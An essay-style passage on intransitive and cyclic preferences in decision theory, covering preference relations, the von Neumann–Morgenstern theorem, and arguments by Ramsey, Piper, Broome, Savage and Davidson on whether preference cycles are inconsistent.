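# Intransitive Preferences as Inconsistency, and Consistency as the Standard of Rational Choice

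## Preference relations, cycles and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, given what they want and believe. Its basic notion is preference. A person prefers tea to coffee when she ranks tea above coffee. Preferences are intransitive when they do not form a single order. The best-known case is a cycle, in which someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Many philosophers and economists hold that such a person is inconsistent and therefore irrational. Some hold that at least one of her three attitudes cannot be a preference, and a minority defend certain cycles as reasonable.

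The dispute matters beyond a few odd cases because expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, assumes that a rational person's preferences contain no cycles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundations in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Other theorists, including the philosopher Adrian Piper and the economists Amartya Sen and Kotaro Suzumura, have studied consistency as a standard of choice that need not start from utility.

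### The relations and their properties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference belongs to someone, concerns value rather than fact, and compares one item with another. The items are mutually exclusive options, such as spending the same week's holiday in Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff.

Logicians usually begin with weak preference. A person weakly prefers a to b, written a ≽ b, when she ranks a above b or is indifferent between them. The other two relations follow by definition:

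- She strictly prefers a to b, written a ≻ b, when a ≽ b and not b ≽ a.
- She is indifferent between a and b, written a ~ b, when a ≽ b and b ≽ a.

A traveller most wants to go to Cardiff and thinks Amsterdam and Bangkok equally good. She strictly prefers Cardiff to each of the other two cities. She is indifferent between Amsterdam and Bangkok, so she weakly prefers each to the other.

Strict preference is asymmetric, meaning that if a ≻ b, then not b ≻ a. If the traveller strictly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she does not weakly prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and so cannot strictly prefer it either. Three destinations form three pairs, and asymmetry constrains each pair separately, without restricting how preferences over different pairs can be combined.

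Preferences are complete when, for every two options a and b, a ≽ b or b ≽ a. They are incomplete if the traveller puts Cardiff first and has never compared Amsterdam with Bangkok. This is different from indifference, which is a judgment that the two are equally desirable. Whether completeness is a reasonable demand depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that if preferences are just dispositions to choose, anyone who must pick something automatically has complete preferences. If they are judgments about which option is more desirable, a person may not have made one for every pair.

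Transitivity requires that, for any three options a, b and c, if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c. A traveller with transitive preferences who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. If weak preference is transitive, so is strict preference. Suppose a ≻ b and b ≻ c. Transitivity gives a ≽ c. If c ≽ a were also true, then a ≽ b would give c ≽ b, which contradicts b ≻ c. Therefore a ≻ c.

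Preferences are acyclic if no chain of strict preferences returns to its start. The traveller's preferences are acyclic if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and does not prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. The definition has to cover chains of every length because four options can form a cycle even when no three of them do. This happens, for example, if someone has a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ d and d ≻ a, but is indifferent between a and c and between b and d.

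### Intransitivity without a cycle

Transitive preferences are always acyclic, but the converse is false. Suppose a person has a ≻ b and b ≻ c but is indifferent between a and c. She violates transitivity, which requires a ≻ c. But her preferences contain no cycle, because she does not strictly prefer c to a.

With three options, we can easily count how much wider intransitivity is. The options form three pairs, and if preferences are complete, each pair can be ranked in three ways (one option above, the other above, or the two level), which makes 27 patterns.

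| Pattern | Example | Number | Transitive | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ranks | a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ≻ c | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Two options level, the third above or below both | a ~ b, a ≻ c, b ≻ c | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| All level | a ~ b, b ~ c, a ~ c | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Two strict steps, ends level | a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ~ c | 6 | No | Yes |
| Two level steps, ends apart | a ~ b, b ~ c, a ≻ c | 6 | No | Yes |
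| Cycle | a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | 2 | No | No |

Fourteen of the 27 possible patterns of preference and indifference among three options are intransitive, and only two of the fourteen are cycles of strict preference. A familiar example of the kind with two indifferences and one strict preference is a long line of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

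Authors define "cyclic" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies it to any loop of weak preferences with at least one strict preference, which Suzumura's consistency condition excludes. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, reserves it for loops in which every step is strict, and treats a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ~ c as a separate way of violating transitivity. The narrower definition is better for judging arguments, since an argument against cycles may not apply to the other twelve patterns. For this reason, Mongin (2012) argues in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump, the argument that a trader could exploit someone with cyclic preferences, does not establish transitivity even if it succeeds.

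### Mr S and the three jobs

The example that philosophers have discussed most comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A cynical department head offers a certain Mr S his choice of three posts:

- a: a full professorship at $5,000
- b: an associate professorship at $5,500
- c: an assistant professorship at $6,000

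Mr S prefers a to b because the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. He prefers b to c for the same reason. But he prefers c to a because the $1,000 difference in salary between them is enough to outweigh rank. His preferences are a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a.

Each comparison has a sensible reason behind it, as Davidson and colleagues concede. Their objection is to the set. They take a rational choice to be one that selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and Mr S has no such option. Whichever post he takes, he prefers one of the other two. (They go on to have the department head sell him one exchange after another.)

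Only cycles cause this trouble. Someone with a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ~ c can take a, since she prefers nothing to it. In general, if a finite set of options contains no cycle, the chooser prefers nothing else to at least one of them, even if her preferences are not fully transitive. If she starts at any option and keeps moving to one she prefers, she never returns to an option she has left, so she must eventually stop.

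The example works only if Mr S holds all three preferences at the same time. If he preferred a to b and b to c on Monday, but had come to prefer c to a by Friday, his preferences might have been transitive on each day. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest treating preferences as dispositions that last over a period, and particular choices as fallible evidence for them. They would take three choices in a circle as evidence of a cycle, but would withdraw that conclusion if they learned that Mr S had changed his mind about a and c along the way.

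He breaks transitivity but satisfies asymmetry, because he ranks each of the three pairs in only one direction. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, shows what follows from applying transitivity to his preferences anyway. Together, a ≻ b and b ≻ c imply a ≻ c, but he also has c ≻ a. Repeating the step from b and from c puts every option both above and below every other.

### From rankings to numbers

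A utility function u assigns a number to each option. It represents a person's preferences when u(a) ≥ u(b) if and only if a ≽ b, so options she ranks higher get higher numbers. On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. One way to build it is to count, for each option, the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If the traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, the counts are 3, 2 and 1.

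No utility function fits Mr S, because it would have to satisfy

u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a),

and no number is greater than itself. Nor does one fit the person with a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ~ c, who would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) = u(a). Her case is less hopeless than his, though. On a finite set, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, acyclic preferences still have a looser numerical representation, in which a ≻ b exactly when u(a) exceeds u(b) by more than some positive threshold, and the threshold may differ from pair to pair. She could have the numbers 3, 2 and 1, with a threshold of one half for neighbours and of three for a and c. No choice of thresholds helps Mr S, since each of his strict preferences still needs a higher number on the left than on the right.

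The numbers so far represent only the order of the options. The traveller's 3, 2, 1 could as well be 100, 2, 1. This is a problem once chance is involved, because averages of such numbers are meaningless. If one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5, an even chance between the first two averages 3 and an even chance between the second two averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but it raises the second average to 5 and so reverses the comparison.

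Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved this by looking at preferences over lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields outcomes with known probabilities, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery that yields it with probability 1. The notation pA + (1 − p)B means the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If we put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, her attitude to risk places Bangkok at 3/4.

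### The axioms and the theorem

The method works only for people whose preferences over lotteries have enough structure. In a common modern statement there are four axioms, where A, B and C stand for any lotteries:

1. Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which B ~ pA + (1 − p)C.
4. Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

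Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Many people object to this when they imagine risking their lives for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence means that a component common to two lotteries does not affect how a person ranks them. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Some presentations, including Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, add a fifth axiom, that a person is indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and the simple lottery that gives the same prizes with the same overall probabilities. Others build this into the definition of a lottery.

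The expected utility of a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that, for all lotteries L and K, L ≽ K exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(K). The function is unique up to positive affine transformation. That is, if u represents her preferences in this way, then another function u′ does so if and only if u′ = ku + m for some constants k > 0 and m. For example, multiplying the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff by 4 and adding 1 changes them from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5, which represent the same preferences. The zero and the unit are conventional, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's on every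 such scale.

A sketch of the proof shows what each axiom contributes. We assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. (If the person is indifferent between all outcomes, any constant function will do.) Continuity implies that the person is indifferent between each outcome x and some lottery between the best and the worst, and we let u(x) be the chance of the best in that lottery. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery L with its matching best–worst lottery without changing L's rank. Multiplying out the probabilities then gives a single best–worst lottery whose chance of the best outcome is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the expected utility of L. Independence also ensures that a greater chance of the best outcome is better than a smaller one. So if L has a higher expected utility than another lottery K, the person prefers L's best–worst counterpart to K's. The person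 is indifferent between each lottery and its counterpart, but we need transitivity to infer that they prefer L to K.

### What the theorem leaves open

Mr S's three preferences among sure outcomes already violate an axiom. Because the theorem is an "if and only if", no utility function makes him an expected-utility maximiser, whatever he thinks about lotteries. It does not follow that he is irrational. Showing that would require a longer argument, which Schwarz lays out. Its first premise is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. The second is the theorem, which is the only mathematical premise. The third is that the function u from the theorem is the agent's true utility function. The conclusion is that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

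Someone who finds Mr S reasonable can accept the theorem and reject the first premise. Some people have responded to the independence axiom in the same way. In a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates independence. Theorists disagree over whether that counts against the people or against the axiom, and the theorem cannot settle this disagreement because both sides accept it.

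Von Neumann and Morgenstern called transitivity "a plausible and generally accepted property". Baumann quotes this phrase before arguing that rationality does not always require transitivity. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) takes it as settled that the axioms entail expected utility theory, at least for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. His main task is to show that rationality requires the axioms.

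## Whether a preference cycle is a logical contradiction

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early and influential version of the charge that cyclic preferences are inconsistent. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), he argued that a person's bets measure how strongly she believes things, and that her degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. He wrote that degrees of belief that broke those laws would be inconsistent in the sense that they violated the laws of preference between options. His first example of a law of preference was that "preferability is a transitive asymmetrical relation".

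This explains why beliefs are inconsistent by appealing to preferences, but it does not explain why preferences themselves are inconsistent. A cycle breaks Ramsey's law, but we still need to know what kind of law it is and why breaking it is inconsistent. Ramsey added that the choices of someone who broke his laws would depend on how the options were presented, and that a cunning bettor could make him lose whatever happened. Those are bad results, but neither is a contradiction. The formal axioms Ramsey used to measure value do not settle the matter either. Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that they secure, at best, consistent units and intervals on a person's scale of value, and that they do not exclude a cycle.

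In logic, a set of sentences is inconsistent when they cannot all be true. We also call a person inconsistent when her beliefs cannot all be true, even though it may be true that she holds each of them. Sometimes "inconsistent" means only that someone has broken a rule of rationality, for instance by failing to do what she has just decided to do. These three senses are easy to confuse, and strictly logical inconsistency is the hardest to establish.

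### Three sentences that can all be true

Mr S, choosing among three academic posts, prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. None of the three sentences that report his preferences is the negation of another. If we write R for the relation and leave open what it stands for, they have the form

Rab, Rbc, Rca.

Sentences of this form are consistent if some relation among three things makes them all true. "Beats" in the game of rock, paper, scissors is such a relation, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

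But "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Carol" and "Carol is taller than Ann" also have this form, and they cannot all be true. The form alone doesn't make them inconsistent, so the inconsistency must come from what "taller than" means. The question about Mr S is therefore whether the meaning of "prefers" allows a cycle, as that of "beats" does, or rules one out, as that of "is taller than" does.

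To get a contradiction out of his preferences, we have to add two premises:

1. a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a (the cycle).
2. If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c (transitivity).
3. So a ≻ c (from 1 and 2).
4. If a ≻ c, then not c ≻ a (asymmetry).
5. So not c ≻ a (from 3 and 4).
6. So c ≻ a and not c ≻ a (from 1 and 5).

For a longer cycle, we apply transitivity more times. If a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ d and d ≻ a, two applications give a ≻ d, which contradicts d ≻ a by asymmetry.

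The argument needs both premises, that preference is transitive and that it is asymmetric. The cycle in rock, paper, scissors involves no contradiction because "beats" is asymmetric but not transitive. Three neighbours can also form a cycle under "lives in the same street as" without contradiction, since that relation is transitive but not asymmetric.

Asymmetry is easier to defend than transitivity. Piper argues that all the sentences may be true together because "H is preferred to F" does not logically imply that F is not preferred to H. This is correct if strict preference is an undefined notion. But the usual definition of strict preference, in terms of weak preference, makes it asymmetric. A critic could reject the definition, but would have to explain what it means to rank c above a, all things considered, while also ranking a above c. Whether a cycle is a contradiction therefore depends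 mainly on transitivity, which does not follow from the definition.

### Wolff's derivation and Piper's objections

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff put the argument to Piper in an email in August 2001, in a version that builds asymmetry into the notation. He replaces every strict preference with its definition in terms of weak preference:

1. The cycle: (a ≽ b and not b ≽ a), and (b ≽ c and not c ≽ b), and (c ≽ a and not a ≽ c).
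2. Transitivity: if (a ≽ b and not b ≽ a) and (b ≽ c and not c ≽ b), then (a ≽ c and not c ≽ a).
3. The first two parts of line 1, with line 2, give: a ≽ c and not c ≽ a.
4. The last part of line 1 is: c ≽ a and not a ≽ c.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give: a ≽ c and not a ≽ c, and also c ≽ a and not c ≽ a.

Piper thinks that this derivation fails, although it looks like exactly what Ramsey's claim requires. She translates it into sentence logic, where a single letter stands for each whole sentence. With P for "a ≽ b", Q for "b ≽ a" and so on, line 2 becomes "if P and not Q, and R and not T, then S and not U". The derivation still ends in a contradiction, but the letters could now stand for any sentences, and nothing marks line 2 as a principle of transitivity or line 1 as a cycle. Piper concludes that Wolff has derived a contradiction from something other than a principle of transitivity and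 a cycle together.

That is a limitation of sentence letters, not of predicate logic. We can write "S weakly prefers x to y" as a relation between a person and two options, as Piper does elsewhere when she symbolises "everyone prefers some one alternative to some other". Transitivity is then a general statement about all options, the cycle is three statements about a, b and c, and Wolff's steps are valid with the structure made explicit.

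Piper's deeper diagnosis concerns the symbols ">" and "≥", which decision theorists borrowed from mathematics, where they relate numbers. In decision theory, she argues, they express someone's attitude towards a pair of options, and the habit of writing "F is preferred to G" hides the person whose attitude it is. This matters logically because descriptions of attitudes are what logicians call intensional contexts, in which we cannot freely swap one name for another name of the same thing. Since Cardiff is the capital of Wales, anything west of Cardiff is west of the capital of Wales. But a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok may not prefer the capital of Wales to Bangkok if she does not know that Cardiff is the capital.

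Wolff's derivation never changes how it refers to an option, so intensionality does not block any of its steps. Piper's diagnosis does, however, remove one reason for accepting line 2, which is that "≻" looks like ">". The relation ">" is transitive because of what numbers are. If "≻" expresses an attitude, its resemblance to ">" is no evidence that the attitude is transitive too.

Piper then asks for whom line 2 is supposed to be true. It is not a prediction about actual people, and she does not think it holds for an ideally rational chooser who is uncertain about the options. If someone prefers peaches to pears and pears to cherries, she finds it hard to see why it should follow that he prefers peaches to cherries. She also denies that line 2 holds for an ideal chooser with full information, because it would seem to imply that someone indifferent between F and G, and between G and H, might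 both prefer F to H and be indifferent between them.

This last argument is mistaken. Line 2 applies only when a ≽ b and not b ≽ a. A person who is indifferent between a and b has b ≽ a, so line 2 does not apply to her. But the peach example does support a fair objection. Wolff has proved that a cycle contradicts transitivity, and anyone who doubts that preferences must be transitive can accept his proof and reject line 2.

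### What contradictory beliefs have in common with a cycle

Decision theorists usually answer that transitivity is a norm describing ideally rational choosers, so people who violate it are no objection. Piper replies that the axiom excludes cycles only from the theory, and some people's choices still form them. In her view, this makes transitivity unlike the laws of logic, since nobody ever finds a sentence and its negation both true. A cycle therefore still seems logically possible, even though the axioms forbid it.

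The comparison is not quite like with like. The law of non-contradiction rules out that p and not-p are both true. It does not rule out that someone believes both, and people sometimes do. A man may rely on the shop being open on Sundays when he plans his weekend, and tell a neighbour that it is closed on Sundays, without ever putting the two together. The sentences

- "He believes that p" and "He believes that not-p"

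can both be true. What he believes cannot be. Nobody infers from the existence of such people that p and not-p are consistent after all. In the same way, the existence of people with cyclic preferences does not show that the preferences are consistent. Piper accepts the parallel for behaviour. Even if cyclic preference is self-contradictory, she says, cyclic choosing is no more impossible than self-contradictory speech.

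She nevertheless resists modelling decision theory on the logic of belief. First, decision theory's standard notation doesn't show that preferences are attitudes, though this is easily fixed by including the person in the notation. Second, a logic of belief has to allow for people with contradictory beliefs, whereas decision theory is meant to be an account of consistent practical reasoning. But these are separate tasks, and a theorist can do both. We can describe the man as having two beliefs about the shop and also say that he ought not to have both.

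A more serious difficulty for the comparison is that beliefs can be true or false, and the options in a preference cannot. A full professorship at $5,000 is not a claim, so it cannot contradict an assistant professorship at $6,000. If Mr S is inconsistent in the same way as the man with the two beliefs, there must be three claims behind his preferences that cannot all be true. The obvious candidates are that a is better than b, that b is better than c, and that c is better than a.

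### The logic of "better than"

The philosopher John Broome has given the best-known argument that these claims contradict one another. He treated betterness as transitive in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and the later work puts the point in terms of comparatives in general. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, states two principles for any comparative "Fer than", where F could be "red", "heavy" or "impressive":

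- Asymmetry: if x is Fer than y, then y is not Fer than x.
- Transitivity: whenever x is Fer than y, and y in turn is Fer than z, x is also Fer than z.

He takes both to be principles of logic. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", so it obeys them too, and no further premises are then needed to derive a contradiction.

Comparisons with no definite answer make an ordering incomplete, but they don't make it intransitive. Broome thinks there is no fact about whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, because nothing settles how size, technical achievement and place in the landscape weigh against each other. His two principles are conditionals, so if neither building is more impressive than the other, the "if" part is false and the principle holds trivially.

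Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, appeal to how people use words to argue that the transitivity of comparatives such as "better than" is a matter of logic, and not just a generalisation from well-behaved examples. Saying that the soup is better than the salad, and the salad better than the dessert, but that the soup is not better than the dessert, sounds wrong in much the same way as "the soup is and isn't better than the salad". They also borrow an example from Samuel Wheeler. If someone invents the word "glof" and says truly that John is glofer than Mary and Mary glofer than Fred, we can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. This is strong evidence, since whatever licenses the inference cannot depend on the subject matter.

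Some comparatives can appear to violate transitivity. With some effort, a person could use "more westerly" so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul more westerly than Tokyo. Dorr and colleagues reply that the phrase, used this way, only looks like a comparative, because it does not combine a meaning of "westerly" with the ordinary meaning of "more". Similarly, someone could stipulate that "all shmugs" means "at least four dogs" without refuting the logic of "all".

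The reply is reasonable, but a critic can object that perhaps "better, all things considered" is also a comparative in appearance only. Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, provided that they have several dimensions that combine non-additively. For example, if one option counted as better than another whenever it did better on most dimensions, three options compared on three dimensions could form a cycle. A defender of transitivity will say that "does better on most dimensions" does not mean "has more goodness", and that only the second is the comparative of "good". The two sides then disagree about which relation we mean when we call one job or outcome better than another, and the logic of "-er" does not settle that.

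A critic of transitivity need not be confused about the language. The philosopher Larry Temkin denies that "better than" is transitive, and Dorr and colleagues, who disagree with him, say that he understands the words very well. They use "valid" to mean that the principle's instances always express necessary truths, as long as we interpret the words uniformly. They do not claim that everyone who understands the principle must accept it. On their view, a logical principle can be controversial, and a person who rejects one may be making a substantive mistake about value.

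### From "better" to "preferred"

Suppose that Broome is right about betterness. Whether this makes Mr S inconsistent depends on what a preference is.

Many decision theorists take preferences to be judgments. Thoma (2021) describes this as a very common conviction that its holders have rarely defended explicitly. If Mr S's preferences are judgments that one post is better than another, he is like the man with two beliefs about the shop. He can hold all of these judgments at once, but they cannot all be true.

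This result does not require preference to be transitive. A person may judge that a is better than b and that b is better than c without ever having compared a with c. Her preferences are then not transitive, because she has none between a and c, but her judgments do not contradict each other. If she later judges that c is better than a, she contradicts her first two judgments, which together imply that a is better than c, whether or not she has drawn that conclusion.

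Broome's account also rules out more than cycles, because he adds that if x is Fer than y, and y is equally as F as z, then x is Fer than z. The coffee drinker cannot tell neighbouring cups apart but prefers the first to the last. If she judged each cup equally as good as the next, her judgments would be inconsistent too, despite containing no cycle of strict preferences. Unlike Mr S, she can easily avoid the inconsistency, because being unable to taste a difference between two cups is not the same as judging them equally good.

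All of this assumes that "better" means the same thing throughout. Piper describes Gertrude, who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla because it is sweeter, vanilla to coffee because of the taste, and coffee to chocolate because it is smoother. Gertrude has not ranked sweetness, taste and texture against one another, and Piper denies that her preferences form a typical cycle. Her three claims about sweetness, taste and smoothness can all be true, so she does not contradict herself. She would contradict herself only if she also judged each flavour better overall than the next. Mr S, by contrast, has weighed prestige against salary in each comparison and judged which post is better overall.

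The argument fails if a preference is a disposition to choose. Mr S would then be disposed to take a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each disposition concerns a choice between a different pair, so they do not conflict. Asymmetry still holds, since he cannot take only a and only c on the same occasion. Transitivity becomes a prediction that people who take a over b and b over c will also take a over c, and a person who falsifies a prediction has not contradicted himself. A theorist can still call Mr S irrational on this view, but only on grounds other than logical contradiction.

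The logic of comparatives can also be applied to preference directly, without going through judgments. Dorr and colleagues extend their principles from adjectives to verbs, including "like at least as much". If preferring a to b just is liking a more than b, then "prefers" works like "is taller than". Someone who likes a more than b and b more than c likes a more than c, and cannot also like c more than a. On this account Mr S cannot have the preferences he reports, and he has misdescribed at least one of his attitudes. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, came close to saying this about his own apparent cycles.

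Preferring something may not be the same as liking it more. Piper counts intentions and resolves as preferences, and people often resolve to take the thing they like less. If Mr S is set on taking c over a because his family needs the money, he may prefer c in Piper's sense and still like a more. All three of his preferences could then be real, because the logic of liking would not apply to his preference for c over a.

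## Transitivity as a condition on having preferences at all

Savage (1972) gives the best-known statement of the view that a cycle shows a lack of preference rather than bad preferences. In *Foundations of Statistics*, he describes learning that he has preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f. He feels uncomfortable, much as he does when he learns that some of his beliefs contradict each other, and he has no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences. When he looks at them side by side, he finds that at least one "is not a preference at all, at least not any more".

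The quotation allows two readings. "Not a preference at all" suggests that Savage only seemed to have three preferences. "Not any more" suggests that he had all three and lost one by thinking about them, in which case people can have cyclic preferences but lose them on reflection. Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, cites the remark in support of her own account of genuine preference. But Savage is only reporting what he finds when he examines himself, and other people might find something else. Donald Davidson, who helped invent Mr S and his three jobs, offers a general argument that anyone's apparent cycle is suspect.

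### Davidson's comparison with length

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argues that we can attribute preferences to someone only if their attitudes mostly fit together. He develops the argument in three of the essays. The earliest, "Mental Events" (1970), compares attitudes with lengths.

Measuring length depends on two principles. One is that "longer than" is transitive. The other is that x is longer than y if x passes a certain observational test against y. Davidson does not specify the test, but it could be laying two rods side by side with their left ends level and seeing which sticks out on the right. Since "longer than" is also asymmetric, the two principles imply that we will never find three rods where a sticks out beyond b, b beyond c, and c beyond a.

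If we seemed to find three such rods, Davidson thinks we could say any of three things:

- "Longer than" is not transitive. But then we could not use numbers to record lengths, and the concept of length would have no application.
- Sticking out is not a test of being longer. But then it is unclear what we meant by "longer".
- The rods were not rigid. Perhaps one of them expanded in the warmth of someone's hand between comparisons.

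He does not think the evidence forces any one of these answers on us. In his view, the principles of length measurement partly constitute the idea of a system of rigid objects. We did not discover them by measuring many rods, and one trio that seemed to violate them would not make us give them up.

Mr S presents us with similar options. We can say that preference is not transitive, that taking one post over another is a poor test of preferring it, or that his attitudes changed while we were testing them. Davidson's argument for taking the last two possibilities seriously has five steps:

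1. We can assign lengths to objects only if "longer than" is transitive among them.
2. We assign attitudes in a similar way. We infer them from what people do and say, with the help of a theory about how beliefs, desires and preferences fit together.
3. The content of an attitude depends on its place among the person's other attitudes.
4. We can therefore attribute attitudes only to someone whom the theory largely fits, and the theory includes standards of consistency.
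5. So if someone appears to have a cycle, we should first suspect that we have misread her.

The third step is the most important. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson imagines offering someone an apple and a pear. She points to the apple, and he records that she has chosen it. He has already assumed that she meant to point, that she was pointing to show her choice, and that she believed the thing was an apple. Even if the largest apple in a box is also the best, she may believe she is choosing the largest without believing she is choosing the best. We can find out which she believes only from her other attitudes, not from her gesture.

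The principle of charity is the policy of interpreting people as mostly consistent and mostly right. Davidson thinks the name is misleading if it suggests kindness. We have to find someone largely consistent before we can accuse her of a mistake, because a mistake has to be about something, and a person who was confused about everything would have no definite beliefs that could be mistaken.

He applies this to cyclic preferences, doubting that we can clearly say what should convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at one time, without changing their mind. He adds that this case is less extreme than that of "heavier than".

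### Davidson's experiments on choice

Davidson had spent several years testing decision theory on human subjects. In an experiment he ran with Merrill Carlsmith, subjects chose between every pair of options in a small set, then did so again in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that subjects could not remember their earlier choices. Davidson and Carlsmith also withheld payments until the end so that subjects could not learn from winning or losing.

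In the early sessions some subjects chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. These circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions every subject was almost perfectly consistent. Davidson then pooled each subject's choices from all the sessions and took the option she had chosen more often in each pair as her real preference. Almost no inconsistencies remained. He concluded that the subjects had apparently had consistent values from the start and had become better at acting on them. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

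The pooled result is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. By the last sessions the subjects were choosing consistently, so those sessions would have made the totals more consistent whatever the subjects had wanted at first. If someone chose c over a in the first two sessions and a over c in the other four, the majority favours a over c. She may have preferred a all along and chosen c twice by mistake, or she may have formed the preference while choosing. Pooling only the early sessions would have been a better test.

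The experiment does support the more modest point that three choices in a circle, made one after another, may reflect three slightly different sets of attitudes. Making choices changed later choices, even without reward or feedback, but the theory Davidson was testing describes a person's attitudes at a single moment.

In "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976), Davidson draws a more general lesson from testing decision theory. He and his colleagues had to decide what behaviour would count as preferring A to B. Once they did, the theory became testable, but it was plainly false except over a very limited range of options. He came to think that one could just as plausibly assume the theory and treat the experiments as tests of the criterion of preference. Similarly, when a pupil measures the angles of a triangle on paper and gets a total of 183 degrees, we check the protractor rather than question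 the geometry.

### Selecting without preferring

Apart from Davidson's argument, there are good reasons to doubt that a person's choices always show her preferences. Economists who work with revealed preference infer what people prefer from what they choose. Amartya Sen criticised this inference in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973) and "Rational Fools" (1977). He argued that people may follow a rule that benefits everyone if all follow it, although each would rather break it herself. He also argued that they may act from commitment, choosing an option they expect to be worse for them than another available to them. An observer who inferred people's preferences directly from such choices would get them wrong.

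People also select when they have no preference. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in "Picking and Choosing" (1977), distinguish choosing an option because one prefers it from picking one when nothing favours either. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup has picked it. Suppose she is indifferent between three tins and tosses a coin to settle each of the three pairs. Two of the eight equally likely patterns are circles, so she will select in a circle a quarter of the time, even though her preferences are transitive.

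A person's selections can therefore be intransitive even when her preferences are transitive. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* also argues this, drawing on Sen. We can treat a chooser's preferences as transitive when her selections are not, just as we can treat a speaker's beliefs as consistent when her assertions are not.

Even a careful experimenter will find it hard to infer people's preferences from what they select. Savage gives the example of a man who feels hot and would most like a swim, then a shower, then a beer. If he takes the swim, we cannot learn how he ranks the other two by offering them afterwards, because he would then be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Savage reports a solution by W. Allen Wallis, in which the man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher.

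The method is ingenious, but it cannot detect a cycle, because the man has to hand in one of six rankings and all six are transitive. If he preferred the swim to the shower, the shower to the beer and the beer to the swim, any ranking he chose would misreport at least one of his preferences. An experimenter who used only this method would never find cyclic preferences, even if many people had them.

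Circular selections may still come from circular preferences. Unlike the shopper, who has no reason to prefer one tin to another, Mr S has a reason for each of his three comparisons, so we cannot explain his choices as picking.

### Two conceptions of preference

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou distinguishes two closely related conceptions of preference in debates about rational choice. When asking whether preferences can form cycles, it is useful to distinguish preference as a single ordering of the options from preference as a comparison between two of them.

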